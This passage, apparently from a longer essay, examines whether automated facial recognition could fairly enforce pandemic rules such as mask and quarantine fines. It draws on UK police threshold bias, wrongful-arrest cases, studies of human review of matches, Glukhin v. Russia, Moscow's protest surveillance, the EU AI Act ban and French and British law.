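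It is hard to say how many useful leads the forces had lost. With the laboratory's good photographs, the software found most of the people on file even at a strict threshold. If police pictures were that good, most of the matches that disappeared must have been of the wrong people. But pictures from security cameras usually score lower, so many correct matches may have gone too. Counting how many leads proved right at each setting would have helped to settle the question, but the figures Wilding and Boffey report count only searches that returned somebody, which can be far more than the number that found the right person. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or about 2%, although some of those searches used a separate database of child abuse images.

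The reversal could have happened without anyone being prejudiced, because the forces wanted more leads. But the extra false matches fell mainly on women, young people and ethnic minorities, and the council knew this when it lowered the threshold, so it can't plead ignorance as a city that had never tested its software could. The council defended itself by saying that people check every match. After the bias came to light, it reissued training and guidance to the database's users, according to a statement quoted by DESIblitz, and it was confident that these safeguards protected the public.

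The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026) to ask whether the police were still using the old algorithm, whether they would have to keep the new one at settings without significant bias, and how many people they had arrested after a wrong match.

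Six days later, Jones told Parliament that the Home Office does not issue guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which had reversed the increase.

The old algorithm still appears to be in use. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, promises forces the new one "from next year". CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the police inspectorate, reports that police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the threshold went up, so it seems unlikely that anyone has tightened the setting much since, though a larger database or better pictures could also have raised the figure.

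### Where the human check failed

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and daughters. Someone had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and the state police had run a face recognition search on a dim still from the shop's security video. The search returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. Detectives showed a line-up of six photographs, including that one, to a security contractor who had watched the video but not seen the theft. She picked Williams. The police held him for about 30 hours after his arrest.

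The line-up only repeated the software's comparison. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone who compared the video with six photographs was quite likely to choose him too. Asking him where he had been that day would have tested the match independently. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people on a face recognition match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Other American police forces have continued to treat a possible match as enough for an arrest, as McConvey (2026) describes in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

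British guidance requires officers to treat a match as intelligence that they must investigate further. This didn't protect Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, whose arrest opens Wilding (2026), *The rise of facial recognition policing*. In January 2026, officers arrested him for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He had never been there and had been working at the time. He spent 10 hours in a cell before detectives arrived and showed him a picture of the suspect, and they laughed at how little he looked like the man.

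Thames Valley Police later told Choudhury that bias in the software might have led to his arrest, but denied racial profiling, saying its officers had looked at the pictures themselves before ordering the arrest. If so, the visual check failed, since the resemblance was so poor that other officers found it funny. The search found Choudhury only because the police had kept a custody photograph from 2021, when they wrongly took him for a suspect after he was attacked on a night out.

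In November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom its officers had wrongly arrested for stalking offences. He was 32nd on the software's list of suggested matches, so the person reviewing the list must have passed over 31 people whom the software had rated as more like the suspect.

In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker passing London Bridge, with a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). He told journalists that the stop lasted about half an hour. An officer comparing Thompson's face with his brother's photograph could easily make the same mistake as the software. Documents could have shown who he was,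 but Thompson had to produce them even though he was not the person the police wanted.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court. They argued that it left officers too free to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. In April 2026, the High Court dismissed the claim, finding that the policy limited those choices clearly enough. The judges did not decide whether the force had done enough to avoid discrimination, because the claimants had not brought a challenge under the equality duty. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reports that the claimants intended to appeal.

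Nobody knows how common such cases are. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. Forces may not know of every case, because some don't record when they use face recognition, and a suspect may never learn what led the police to them.

### How well people review matches

Experiments give more reason to doubt the human check. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, David White and colleagues (2015) gave people a photograph and a list of similar faces that passport-screening software had picked from a large database, and asked which face, if any, showed the same person. Participants were wrong more than half the time for adults and more than 60% of the time for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial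 examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate, so careful selection and training seem to help much more than practice.

People also lean towards an answer they have already been given. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some saw a label with an earlier verdict on whether the faces matched. The label shifted their ratings by about one step on the scale, whether they thought the verdict came from a computer or a person. They could still tell matching from non-matching pairs just as well, but they needed less evidence to agree with the label than to reject it.

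Better software may make reviewers less alert, because they rarely see it fail. *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (Papesh and Goldinger, 2014) compared tests in which half of the photo pairs showed two different people with tests in which only a tenth did. Participants missed a larger share of the mismatches when mismatches were rare. Letting them look again or correct their answers did not remove the effect. At a city's fines office, mismatches could be far rarer than one in ten. If one match in 500 were wrong and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, she would see a wrong one about once every four hours.

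Police officers did little better on the street. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition and reported in 2019 that staff had rejected 16 of 42 alerts as not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they checked, 14 were the wrong person. Even if staff were right to reject all 16, they had let through at least 14 of 30 false alerts. False alerts are much rarer now because the software has improved, but that doesn't show that officers have become better at spotting them.

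A reviewer who catches half of the false matches would halve the number of wrongful fines. With Corsight's software, raising the threshold by 3.5 points would have about the same effect. Human review is still worthwhile, especially when the reviewer is skilled and independent. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that combining one forensic examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's gave better results than combining two examiners' judgements. But the examiners in that study judged the faces without first seeing the algorithm's answer.

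Police practice is often further from that ideal. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Inspectors also found that users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people, and that in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately. In August, the ICO had found that forces complied inconsistently with its standards, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

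A health authority could give its reviewers evidence other than faces to check. For a suspected quarantine breach, they could check whether the camera is near the person's home, or phone the person to ask. For a missing mask, there may be little else to check, because almost anyone might have been on a given train. The reviewer would have to rely on the faces or leave wrongly fined people to prove they were somewhere else.

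### The duty to look for bias

South Wales Police also cited human checks in its defence in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had walked past the force's live cameras twice. He won on privacy and data protection grounds and under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies in Britain to consider how their decisions may affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities.

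The court found that the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, either by testing it or by having it tested independently. It did not find that the software was in fact biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges understood, but they held that this did not excuse the force from its own duty. Having an officer review each match before anyone acted on it did not meet the duty either. The duty concerns what a public body considers when it makes a decision, so a check at the end of the process can't replace it. The judges also noted that people make mistakes too.

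A council that fined people for not wearing masks would have the same duty. It would need test results for its own software and could not rely on a vendor's assurance like the one Sowana gave Wafer City. The duty also continues after the council buys the system. Essex Police, for example, commissioned tests while it was using its cameras, and paused the cameras when one study suggested a racial difference.

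But a public body can meet the duty and still choose a biased setting, because the law requires it only to give equality proper weight. The police chiefs knew about the bias in the national database when they lowered the threshold, and *Bridges* does not establish whether they gave it enough weight. Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. The government now plans a law requiring independent tests for bias. That would strengthen the duty to investigate, but might still let the police choose the threshold.

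### Whether better software answers the argument about race

Some critics object to police use of face recognition however accurate it is. In *Race, again* (2019), Fabio Bacchini and Ludovica Lorusso argue that it reinforces existing racial disparities in stops, investigations, arrests and imprisonment. They also argue that it leads Black people to experience more discrimination and to identify more strongly as Black, and they link both to further harm. They conclude that every use of the technology risks discrimination, even if the software is free of racism, because police use it in a society where racism persists.

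Better software can answer some of the objections about policing. If it never mistook one person for another, it would not lead the police to innocent people who resemble a suspect, and any racial difference in such errors would disappear. But it would not change who is on file, where the cameras are or whom officers decide to scan.

Police officers in South Wales can photograph a person with a phone and search for the face. In 2025, they scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, but only about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026). They were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned relative to population, and about 2.6 times as likely relative to arrests. Perfect software would not change either ratio, because the officer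 chooses the person before the search begins. The choice may have explanations other than prejudice, for example if officers mostly scan people without documents on them. The force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach.

Choudhury's arrest shows how one unfair suspicion can lead to another. The police wrongly suspected him in 2021 and kept his photograph, which allowed them to wrongly suspect him again five years later. Software that made no errors would have spared him the second arrest, but it would still catch people with old custody photographs more easily than people without them.

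It is harder to show that face recognition *reinforces* these disparities, because that requires a comparison with what officers would do without it. Officers could stop the same people without scanning them, and a reliable scan might let an innocent person go sooner. But if scanning is easy, officers may stop people they would otherwise have left alone. The South Wales figures can't settle this, because they don't include comparable stops made without a scan.

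Bacchini and Lorusso's argument applies most clearly to handheld scans, where an officer chooses whom to scan. It is weaker for a fixed camera at a station entrance, which checks everyone who walks in, and mask fines would more often rely on fixed cameras. But people still decide which stations get cameras and which photographs go on file, so accuracy alone would not make premise 6 true.

### The police case

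The police can reply that these cases are rare and the benefits are large. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in 2024–25. According to Bot Mutiny, police in Western Australia scanned about 1.38 million faces in a five-month trial, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. In Thompson's case, the force's lawyer called misidentification "a vanishingly small problem".

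The police also point out that a match doesn't authorise an arrest. According to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, an officer on the spot decides what to do after a live alert and must have reasonable grounds before arresting anyone. False alerts are so few that an imperfect human check does limited damage. If officers caught half of ten false alerts a year, there would be about five wrongful stops. This defence is much stronger for live cameras with short watchlists than for the national database, where nearly three quarters of searches return somebody.

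A correct match can still lead officers to someone who has done nothing wrong. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office. The other 79 were presumably complying. Few people will object to checks on sex offenders, but a quarantine list would raise the same issue. A woman whose order ended yesterday might still be on the list, and a correct match could lead police to stop her even though she was free to go out.

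Evidence of the wider benefits is mixed. The Home Office reports that crime fell by 10.5% in the part of Croydon with fixed cameras, compared with the year before. Wilding, who examined an earlier police figure, found that crime had risen in one of the areas immediately around the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards. The police told the High Court that each arrest cost 53.9% more by traditional methods. That figure included officers' hours but not the price of the technology, and it was not adjusted for the seriousness of the offences. Theft was the most common offence in the arrests Wilding analysed.

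These benefits do not carry over easily to health rules. A city might accept some wrongful stops to make an arrest for a violent crime, because that arrest may prevent serious harm. A mask fine prevents very little harm, so a system that issued thousands of them would need a much lower error rate to do as little harm relative to its benefits.

### Trust in the people who run it

Whether people accept the police's case depends partly on what they already think of the police. Yesberg and colleagues used a survey of Londoners done for a May 2019 London Policing Ethics Panel report. Worry about privacy was the main reason respondents rejected live face recognition, and trust in the police seemed either to ease that worry or to outweigh it.

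This was a survey rather than an experiment, so it can't show that increasing trust in the police would lead people to accept the cameras. It also took place before the pandemic, when the question was about crime. Londoners might have answered differently about a system meant to protect them from infection, or one that could lead to fines for breaking distancing rules.

The researchers note that bad encounters with the police damage trust more than good ones build it. If so, a few mistaken stops could reduce support for a force more than many correct ones increase it, even where the software is nearly always right. They also worried about a vicious circle during lockdown, in which people who distrust the police comply less, the police turn to more intrusive powers, and trust falls further.

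## Objections about civil liberties, and what the law allows

Premise 7 is that equal treatment is reason enough to adopt the system. To test it, suppose that the other six premises are true, so that the city's cameras film every public place, its software never mistakes one person for another, everyone's face is on file, and each fine hurts rich and poor alike.

People could still object to this system, and some of their objections get stronger as the software improves. The less often it mistakes one person for another, the more useful it is for following someone around a city.

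Even if the cameras record everyone alike, some people have much more to lose than most shoppers do. A record of her movements could matter a great deal, for example, to a woman hiding from a violent former partner who works for the police.

### Anonymity in a crowd

People in public can see one another, but mostly don't know or ask who the others are. Sharon and Koops (2021), in *The ethics of inattention*, explain this with the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of civil inattention. Strangers who pass in the street usually glance at each other and look away, which acknowledges the other person but shows that they have no particular interest in each other. This gives people some privacy even on a crowded tram.

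The custom of leaving strangers alone in public works only if people can see that others are following it. Sharon and Koops imagine a tram passenger holding up a phone. She may be checking her make-up or photographing a stranger to search for his face, and the stranger can't tell which. A street camera creates the same uncertainty. Bykovsky, in Moscow, mistook one for part of his intercom.

Sharon and Koops mainly discuss private people with phones, and their argument applies less directly to the state. A supporter could say that software intrudes less than any neighbour, because it doesn't keep data on people who aren't on its list. London's live system works roughly this way. According to the High Court, it immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match and blurs their faces on the operator's screen.

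Supporters can also reply by citing Goffman, who thought that people earn civil inattention by behaving properly. A passenger without a mask during an epidemic has arguably given others a reason to look. A mask system that identifies only unmasked faces would fit this view fairly well, but a quarantine system would not, because it checks every passer-by.

Lawyers disagree about how much privacy people have in the street. Simone Kuhlmann, in a chapter of Matulionyte and Zalnieriute's *Facial Recognition Technology across the Globe* (2024), argues that people can't expect privacy where anyone can see them. She says a brief scan that only identifies people doesn't necessarily breach the right to private life, though it does interfere with the right to data protection. The European Court of Human Rights takes a broader view in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), holding that private life can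 include dealings with others in public, especially once the authorities keep a systematic record. The court's view seems closer to ordinary experience. A stranger who sees a woman enter an abortion clinic learns very little about her, but face recognition can link her name to a visit she may not have told her family about.

### Protest under a rule against gathering

Silkie Carlo, one of the two people who challenged London's police in court, avoids protests and public events where the police use live face recognition, according to Page. This is weak evidence that the technology keeps people away in general, since she runs a campaign against it. The judges excluded or gave no weight to much of her written evidence because it was opinion. But they accepted that face recognition can affect the rights to free expression and assembly, and they relied on the requirement that the police consider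 this before each deployment.

Many people feel discouraged from demonstrating when they fear being identified, according to a 2020 report by the United Nations human rights chief, which the European court quotes. The quoted passage doesn't estimate how many. The report explains that a crowd used to give each protester some protection against being singled out. Police have long filmed demonstrations, but face recognition lets them identify many or all of the people there.

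Health rules make this problem worse because everyone at a demonstration is breaking the rules during a strict lockdown that bans gatherings. A perfect system would fine 5,000 people at a protest and 5,000 people at a street party equally, but after the protest the government would also have a list of 5,000 of its critics. The European court gives extra protection to personal data about peaceful protest because it reveals political opinions.

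The ban would deter many protesters even without cameras. But people who break such a ban now can often count on the police being unable to identify most of them. Some would call this a defect in enforcement, while others see it as one of the few ways to protest against a government that bans gatherings for longer than the disease requires.

### What the holder of the records gains

An accurate record lets officials answer questions that have nothing to do with health. Suppose a trade union meets every Tuesday evening in a city of a million, on a street that 2,000 people use that evening. If the passers-by were a random selection of residents, the chance that a given person passed on three particular Tuesdays would be 0.002³, or 8 in a billion, and the expected number of such people in the whole city would be 0.008. Anyone the cameras saw on all three evenings would therefore almost certainly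 be a member, or someone who lives or works nearby, and an official could compile a membership list without asking the union.

Records can also let police turn several small offences into a large one. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights media project whose 2022 report the European court quotes, points out that police can bring charges up to a year after a protest. It warns that they can use this delay to time court hearings so that someone faces charges of repeated violations, which carry much heavier penalties. An official with a year of records can choose whom to treat this way and when.

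How serious this is depends on what records the city keeps. A system for mask fines needs to store evidence only about people it fines, and only until they have paid or appealed. If it kept nothing else, nobody could later use its records to work out who was at a union meeting. But the cameras and the database of faces would remain, and a future government could start keeping more records by changing a setting.

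### The public-health reply

Supporters can accept that all of these harms are real and still think the cameras are worthwhile. Someone who breaks quarantine puts other people at risk without their consent, and those people have rights too. During Covid-19, governments also imposed much harsher restrictions than a camera scan, such as forbidding people to visit dying relatives.

Cameras might leave people with more freedom overall. If a city could reliably keep a few thousand infected people at home, it might not need to confine everyone else. This is one of the best arguments for a quarantine watchlist, but it depends on finding most infected people early. Moscow had both the cameras and the list, and it still ordered nearly everyone to stay at home.

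European human rights law allows governments to limit the right to private life to protect health. In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a system that required parents to vaccinate their children, including a fine for a father who refused. The same court would probably accept considerable intrusion during a deadly epidemic. But there is little evidence that face recognition reduced infections, whereas decades of medical research supported the vaccines.

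Emergency powers can also be temporary. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 set most of its powers to expire after two years. A law on health cameras could do the same, but it would have to make the city delete the photographs and disconnect the software. Otherwise the equipment could still be put to another use after the power to fine people expired.

### Moscow's cameras after 2020

Moscow is the best-known example of function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than the one it was introduced for. The city had face recognition before the pandemic, although the usual account is that it introduced the technology against the virus and then turned it on protesters. It had more than 3,000 cameras with live face recognition by September 2017, and it added cameras in the underground in 2018. Police apparently used the system against a protester in August 2019, six months before they used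 it to enforce quarantine.

The network had about 100,000 connected cameras in March 2020. According to the European Court of Human Rights, all of the city's cameras, about 175,000, had face recognition software by September, and there were more than 220,000 cameras by 2022. Quarantine gave officials a popular reason to connect the rest of the cameras, though the city might have done so without an epidemic.

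OVD-Info counted 219 cases in 2018 in which Russian police detained protesters after an event had ended, usually one or two people per event. Police began to do this widely in 2020. After the protests of January 2021, officers detained people at work, in university classes, in cafés and on trains, and took one person out of a school lesson. OVD-Info attributes the increase to face recognition and the monitoring of social networks. Its evidence is mostly indirect, because police rarely mention the technology in their files. But officers had identified many people who weren't public figures, and some officers spoke of using face recognition.

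After reviewing more than 2,000 court cases, Reuters also found in March 2023 that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, and that after the invasion of Ukraine police used them to stop people before they could protest. In April 2023, Moscow's military commissar said that officials were using the city's cameras to find conscripts.

OVD-Info also observes that Russian police did not use face recognition on a large scale against people who jaywalked or travelled without a ticket, and concludes that the real purpose was to persecute opponents. Even if the software treated all protesters alike, enforcement was unequal because officials chose to use it against protesters rather than fare-dodgers.

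Function creep also happens in democracies, usually with more public discussion. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that British officials have set out a policy, with safeguards, for using live face recognition in administrative immigration enforcement. Carlo's group, Big Brother Watch, criticised the expansion. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistakes in official records could lead the system to flag the wrong people. Police had justified the cameras mainly as a way to catch criminals, so the policy is a step towards using them for administrative breaches like those a health fine would punish.

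### *Glukhin v. Russia*

The protester, Nikolay Glukhin, took the Moscow underground on 23 August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. The figure held a banner about the case. Someone posted photographs and a video on a public Telegram channel, and the police anti-extremism unit found them the next day.

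The pictures contained no information about who he was, but the police identified him within two days. They arrested him at an underground station on 30 August and, by his account, told him that the cameras had recognised him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. A person may protest alone in Russia without telling the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". The court decided that the cardboard figure counted as such an object because it had a prop to hold it up.

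In July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, call the ruling the court's first on whether the technology is compatible with human rights.

The judges first had to decide whether the police had used face recognition at all. The police documents contained no record of it, and Russian law did not require officers to keep one. The court accepted that they had used it, because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly and the government did not deny using the technology. Without a duty to keep records, people who want to challenge such a system may never be able to prove that it was used on them.

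The court accepted that the police had some basis in Russian law, but it had "strong doubts" that the law was good enough. It set no limits on the situations in which police could use face recognition, the people they could look for or the seriousness of the offence. The judges also considered whether using face recognition on Glukhin had been necessary in a democratic society. They regarded the technology as particularly intrusive and said that live use requires the highest level of justification. Glukhin's offence was minor and peaceful, and nobody claimed he had endangered anyone. The judges also thought that using the technology to find peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting.

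Russia had to pay him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. But Russia had stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and had stopped communicating with the court about the case months before that, so the judgment could do little to restrain Moscow's police. The judgment has more influence in countries that are still parties to the Convention.

The judgment does not ban face recognition. The court said it was deciding only whether the police had been justified in using it on Glukhin, and it acknowledged that modern identification techniques are important in fighting serious crime. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, also interprets the ruling to mean that the technology is highly intrusive but not inherently incompatible with fundamental rights.

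Like Glukhin's fine, a mask fine would be a small penalty for an administrative offence, and it would rely on a technology that the court considers highly intrusive. But a government could argue that people without masks endanger others, which nobody said of Glukhin. The government would also usually learn nothing about their politics.

### An automatic fine for standing too close

A European court would first check that a sufficiently clear law authorised the face recognition system. It would then apply a proportionality test. The details vary between courts, but in general the system must have a legitimate aim, work, be no more intrusive than needed, and do enough good to justify the intrusion.

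Suppose the law requires people to stay two metres apart. Two friends from different households stand one metre apart in a square for ten minutes. A camera measures the gap, software identifies both from a national register of photographs, and each receives a €100 fine a week later.

The first step, showing a legitimate aim, is easy because the European Convention lists the protection of health among the reasons for limiting the right to private life. A city could add that it wants to enforce the rule without prejudice, which is also a respectable aim.

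The second step is to ask whether the fines would help. Kuhlmann explains that here the EU's Court of Justice rejects only measures that are manifestly inappropriate. It accepted fingerprints in passports despite a considerable error rate, and the automated screening of air passengers' data despite many false positives. A city could probably pass this step by arguing that people keep their distance when they expect a fine. A stricter judge might ask for evidence of fewer infections, especially since Covid-19 spread much less easily outdoors.

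The city would have more trouble with the third step, which is to determine whether something less intrusive would work about as well. It could mark the ground, limit the number of people in the square or send staff to talk to them. It could also connect the camera to a loudspeaker that plays a request to move apart, which doesn't require identifying anybody. The loudspeaker might even be better at separating people, because they would hear it while still close together, whereas a letter would arrive a week later.

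Supporters would reply that people soon learn to ignore a loudspeaker, and they may be right, but the court would compare the system with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing. If warnings prevented 70% of breaches and fines raised this to 80%, only the extra 10 percentage points would count in favour of face recognition. The city would need to try the warnings first to know these figures. If its aim was to avoid prejudice, it could have officers check squares in a random order, as in the lottery.

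The last step is to weigh the benefit against the intrusion. Suppose a camera records 100 pairs of people standing too close in an afternoon, and 80 pairs live together, which the rule allows. The system can't pick out these pairs without identifying all 200 people and looking up their addresses. It would therefore check the names and homes of 160 people who had done nothing wrong in order to fine 40. The benefit is a somewhat lower risk of infection outdoors, and *Glukhin* suggests that a court would want a stronger reason.

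The distancing fine would therefore probably fail at the third step, and perhaps at the fourth. The result could be different for a far deadlier disease, or for a short watchlist of people with confirmed infections who had already left home several times. In those cases, each breach would be more dangerous and a loudspeaker would be little help. Even perfectly equal enforcement would do little to help the distancing fine pass these steps, because the system would still identify just as many innocent people.

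### The European Union's ban on live identification

The EU's AI Act goes further than a case-by-case test. Since February 2025, it has banned police and other law enforcement bodies from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with a few exceptions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints the ban in *Article 5*. A country that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own law allowing them.

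The first exception covers searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, which are unrelated to health fines. Another, in Article 5, covers people suspected of a crime that is on a list in the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list has 16 kinds of crime, including terrorism, murder and rape. Breaking quarantine is not on it, so the exception would not apply even if the maximum sentence were long enough, as it is in Russia, where the worst breaches carry up to seven years. Someone who deliberately infected another person might be covered, because the list also includes grievous bodily injury.

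The remaining exception, the most promising for a health authority, allows live identification to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. A person with a lethal infection who is on her way to a care home could be such a threat, but a passenger without a mask almost certainly isn't, because nobody knows whether he is infected or whom he might infect. The Act also allows police to use the technology only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, whereas mask cameras detect anyone with a bare face. And fines are poorly suited to preventing an imminent threat, because they punish a breach after it has happened.

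Each use under an exception normally needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. A city could not realistically get that approval for thousands of fines.

One of two possible ways around the ban is to have a health department issue the fines instead of the police. The ban covers only law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences and threats to public security. This might not work, because an offence can count as criminal even if national law calls it administrative. In 2021, the Court of Justice decided that Latvian traffic offences were criminal for one purpose of data protection law. If the ban didn't apply, the EU's general data protection law would still normally forbid using biometric data to identify people, but it allows exceptions for substantial public interests and for public health if a law provides suitable safeguards.

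A mask fine doesn't require live identification, so the city could also store the footage and identify people overnight. The Act does not ban this, but treats it as high-risk. Law enforcement bodies may not use such searches in an untargeted way, without a link to a crime or a missing person. If a mask offence counted as criminal, each picture of a bare face might provide that link, and the rule would then protect people less than it appears to.

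A regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, reports that the regulation added two prohibited practices and removed nothing already in force. The ban on live identification therefore remains, and the additions concern sexual images. But the regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems such as those that identify people in stored footage. Until then, people whom the authorities search for in such footage will have to rely mainly on data protection law.

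### Fines that no person decided

The attraction of Eye'Wana was that no officer would be involved. European law makes this the hardest part to achieve.

Under general EU data protection law, people have a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects, such as fines, that a machine makes alone. A national law can allow such decisions if it includes safeguards. If the decision uses biometric data, there must also be explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Kuhlmann explains that the EU's separate directive on police data similarly prohibits automated decisions based on biometric data unless suitable measures protect the person's rights.

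The AI Act is stricter. Even when an exception allows live identification, nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects for a person based solely on the system's output. The same rule will apply to police searches of stored footage when the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect.

Having a city employee click "approve" on every fine might not be enough to make the decisions human. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By similar reasoning, fines would still be automated decisions if an employee approved 1,000 matches a day without really checking them.

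This is a problem for the equal-treatment claim. Its supporters want to remove human judgement because people are prejudiced, but the law requires it because machines make mistakes and can't recognise a good excuse. A reviewer who checks the distance or looks up an exemption without ever seeing the person's face could partly satisfy both. Someone still has to compare the faces to confirm the match, however, and that person can usually guess the offender's race.

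The main possibilities in the EU are as follows:

| System | Position under EU law |
|---|---|
| Cameras that count masks without identifying anyone | Outside the ban |
| A quarantine app that checks its user's selfie | Outside the ban, but data protection law applies |
| Live police search for people on a quarantine list | Banned, except perhaps for a specific and imminent threat to life |
| Live mask fines by police | Banned |
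| Mask fines from stored footage | Not banned outright, but hard to justify, and a person would have to decide |

### The French ruling on lockdown drones

A French case shows that cameras can break the law even if nobody uses them to identify people. From March 2020, the Paris police flew drones to look for gatherings that broke lockdown rules. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and the Human Rights League asked the courts to stop the flights. On 18 May 2020, a judge of the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ordered the police to end them immediately.

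The police said that the drones flew at 80 to 100 metres, filmed with a wide angle and recorded nothing. Officers used the live pictures only to decide where to send patrols. The judge accepted this purpose as legitimate. But the drones had a zoom and could fly lower, so they could film identifiable people. The police were therefore processing personal data, and no regulation authorised them to do so. They could resume the flights only if the government issued such a regulation after consulting the data protection authority, or if they fitted the drones with something that made identification impossible.

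The police then added software that blurred people before an officer saw the pictures. In December 2020, the Council of State ruled that this wasn't enough for the surveillance of gatherings, because the drone still captured clear images before the software blurred them.

The rulings were based on a lack of rules, so the government could respond by passing a law. The Constitutional Council struck down its first attempt in May 2021, but a second law, in January 2022, allowed police drones for a list of purposes, including the security of gatherings, counter-terrorism and rescue. Enforcing health rules is not on the list, and the law forbids automated face recognition on the drones. Although the litigation did not end the use of police drones in France, it forced Parliament to decide in public what they could be used for, and there was no such public decision in Moscow.

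### Britain's unfinished legislation

Britain is no longer in the EU, and it has no law specifically about face recognition. Police rely on their general powers, data protection law and their own policies. After the *Bridges* judgment of 2020, the police needed clearer criteria for where to use live cameras and whom to look for.

London's policy now allows live face recognition in three situations: in hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where police have intelligence that a particular person will be present. Using cameras to detect unmasked faces fits none of these. The claimants in the High Court case did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the ruling gives little indication of whether a court would accept using the cameras to enforce a minor offence.

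Parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026, making it easier for British organisations to automate important decisions fully. Decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies a person, are still more restricted. A system that fined people for not wearing masks without any human involvement would therefore still need a law to authorise it and a way for people to challenge the fines.

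The UK government wants to write a law for face recognition. It held a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026 and announced its plans in the King's Speech in May. In July, members of the House of Lords pressed the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, on why the law was taking so long and why police had moved from vans to fixed cameras in the meantime, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. She replied that there was already a legal basis but that 43 police forces needed consistent rules.

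The government published its proposals on 4 November, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The law would cover other public bodies as well as the police. A new independent body would monitor how they use the technology and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using it. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) adds that the plan applies to law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales.

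The Home Office also promises that police use will be proportionate and "intelligence led", so that officers use the cameras only where they believe wanted people could be. That seems to rule out mask cameras, which are not used to find particular people. The promise might allow a quarantine watchlist if people who had left home counted as wanted.

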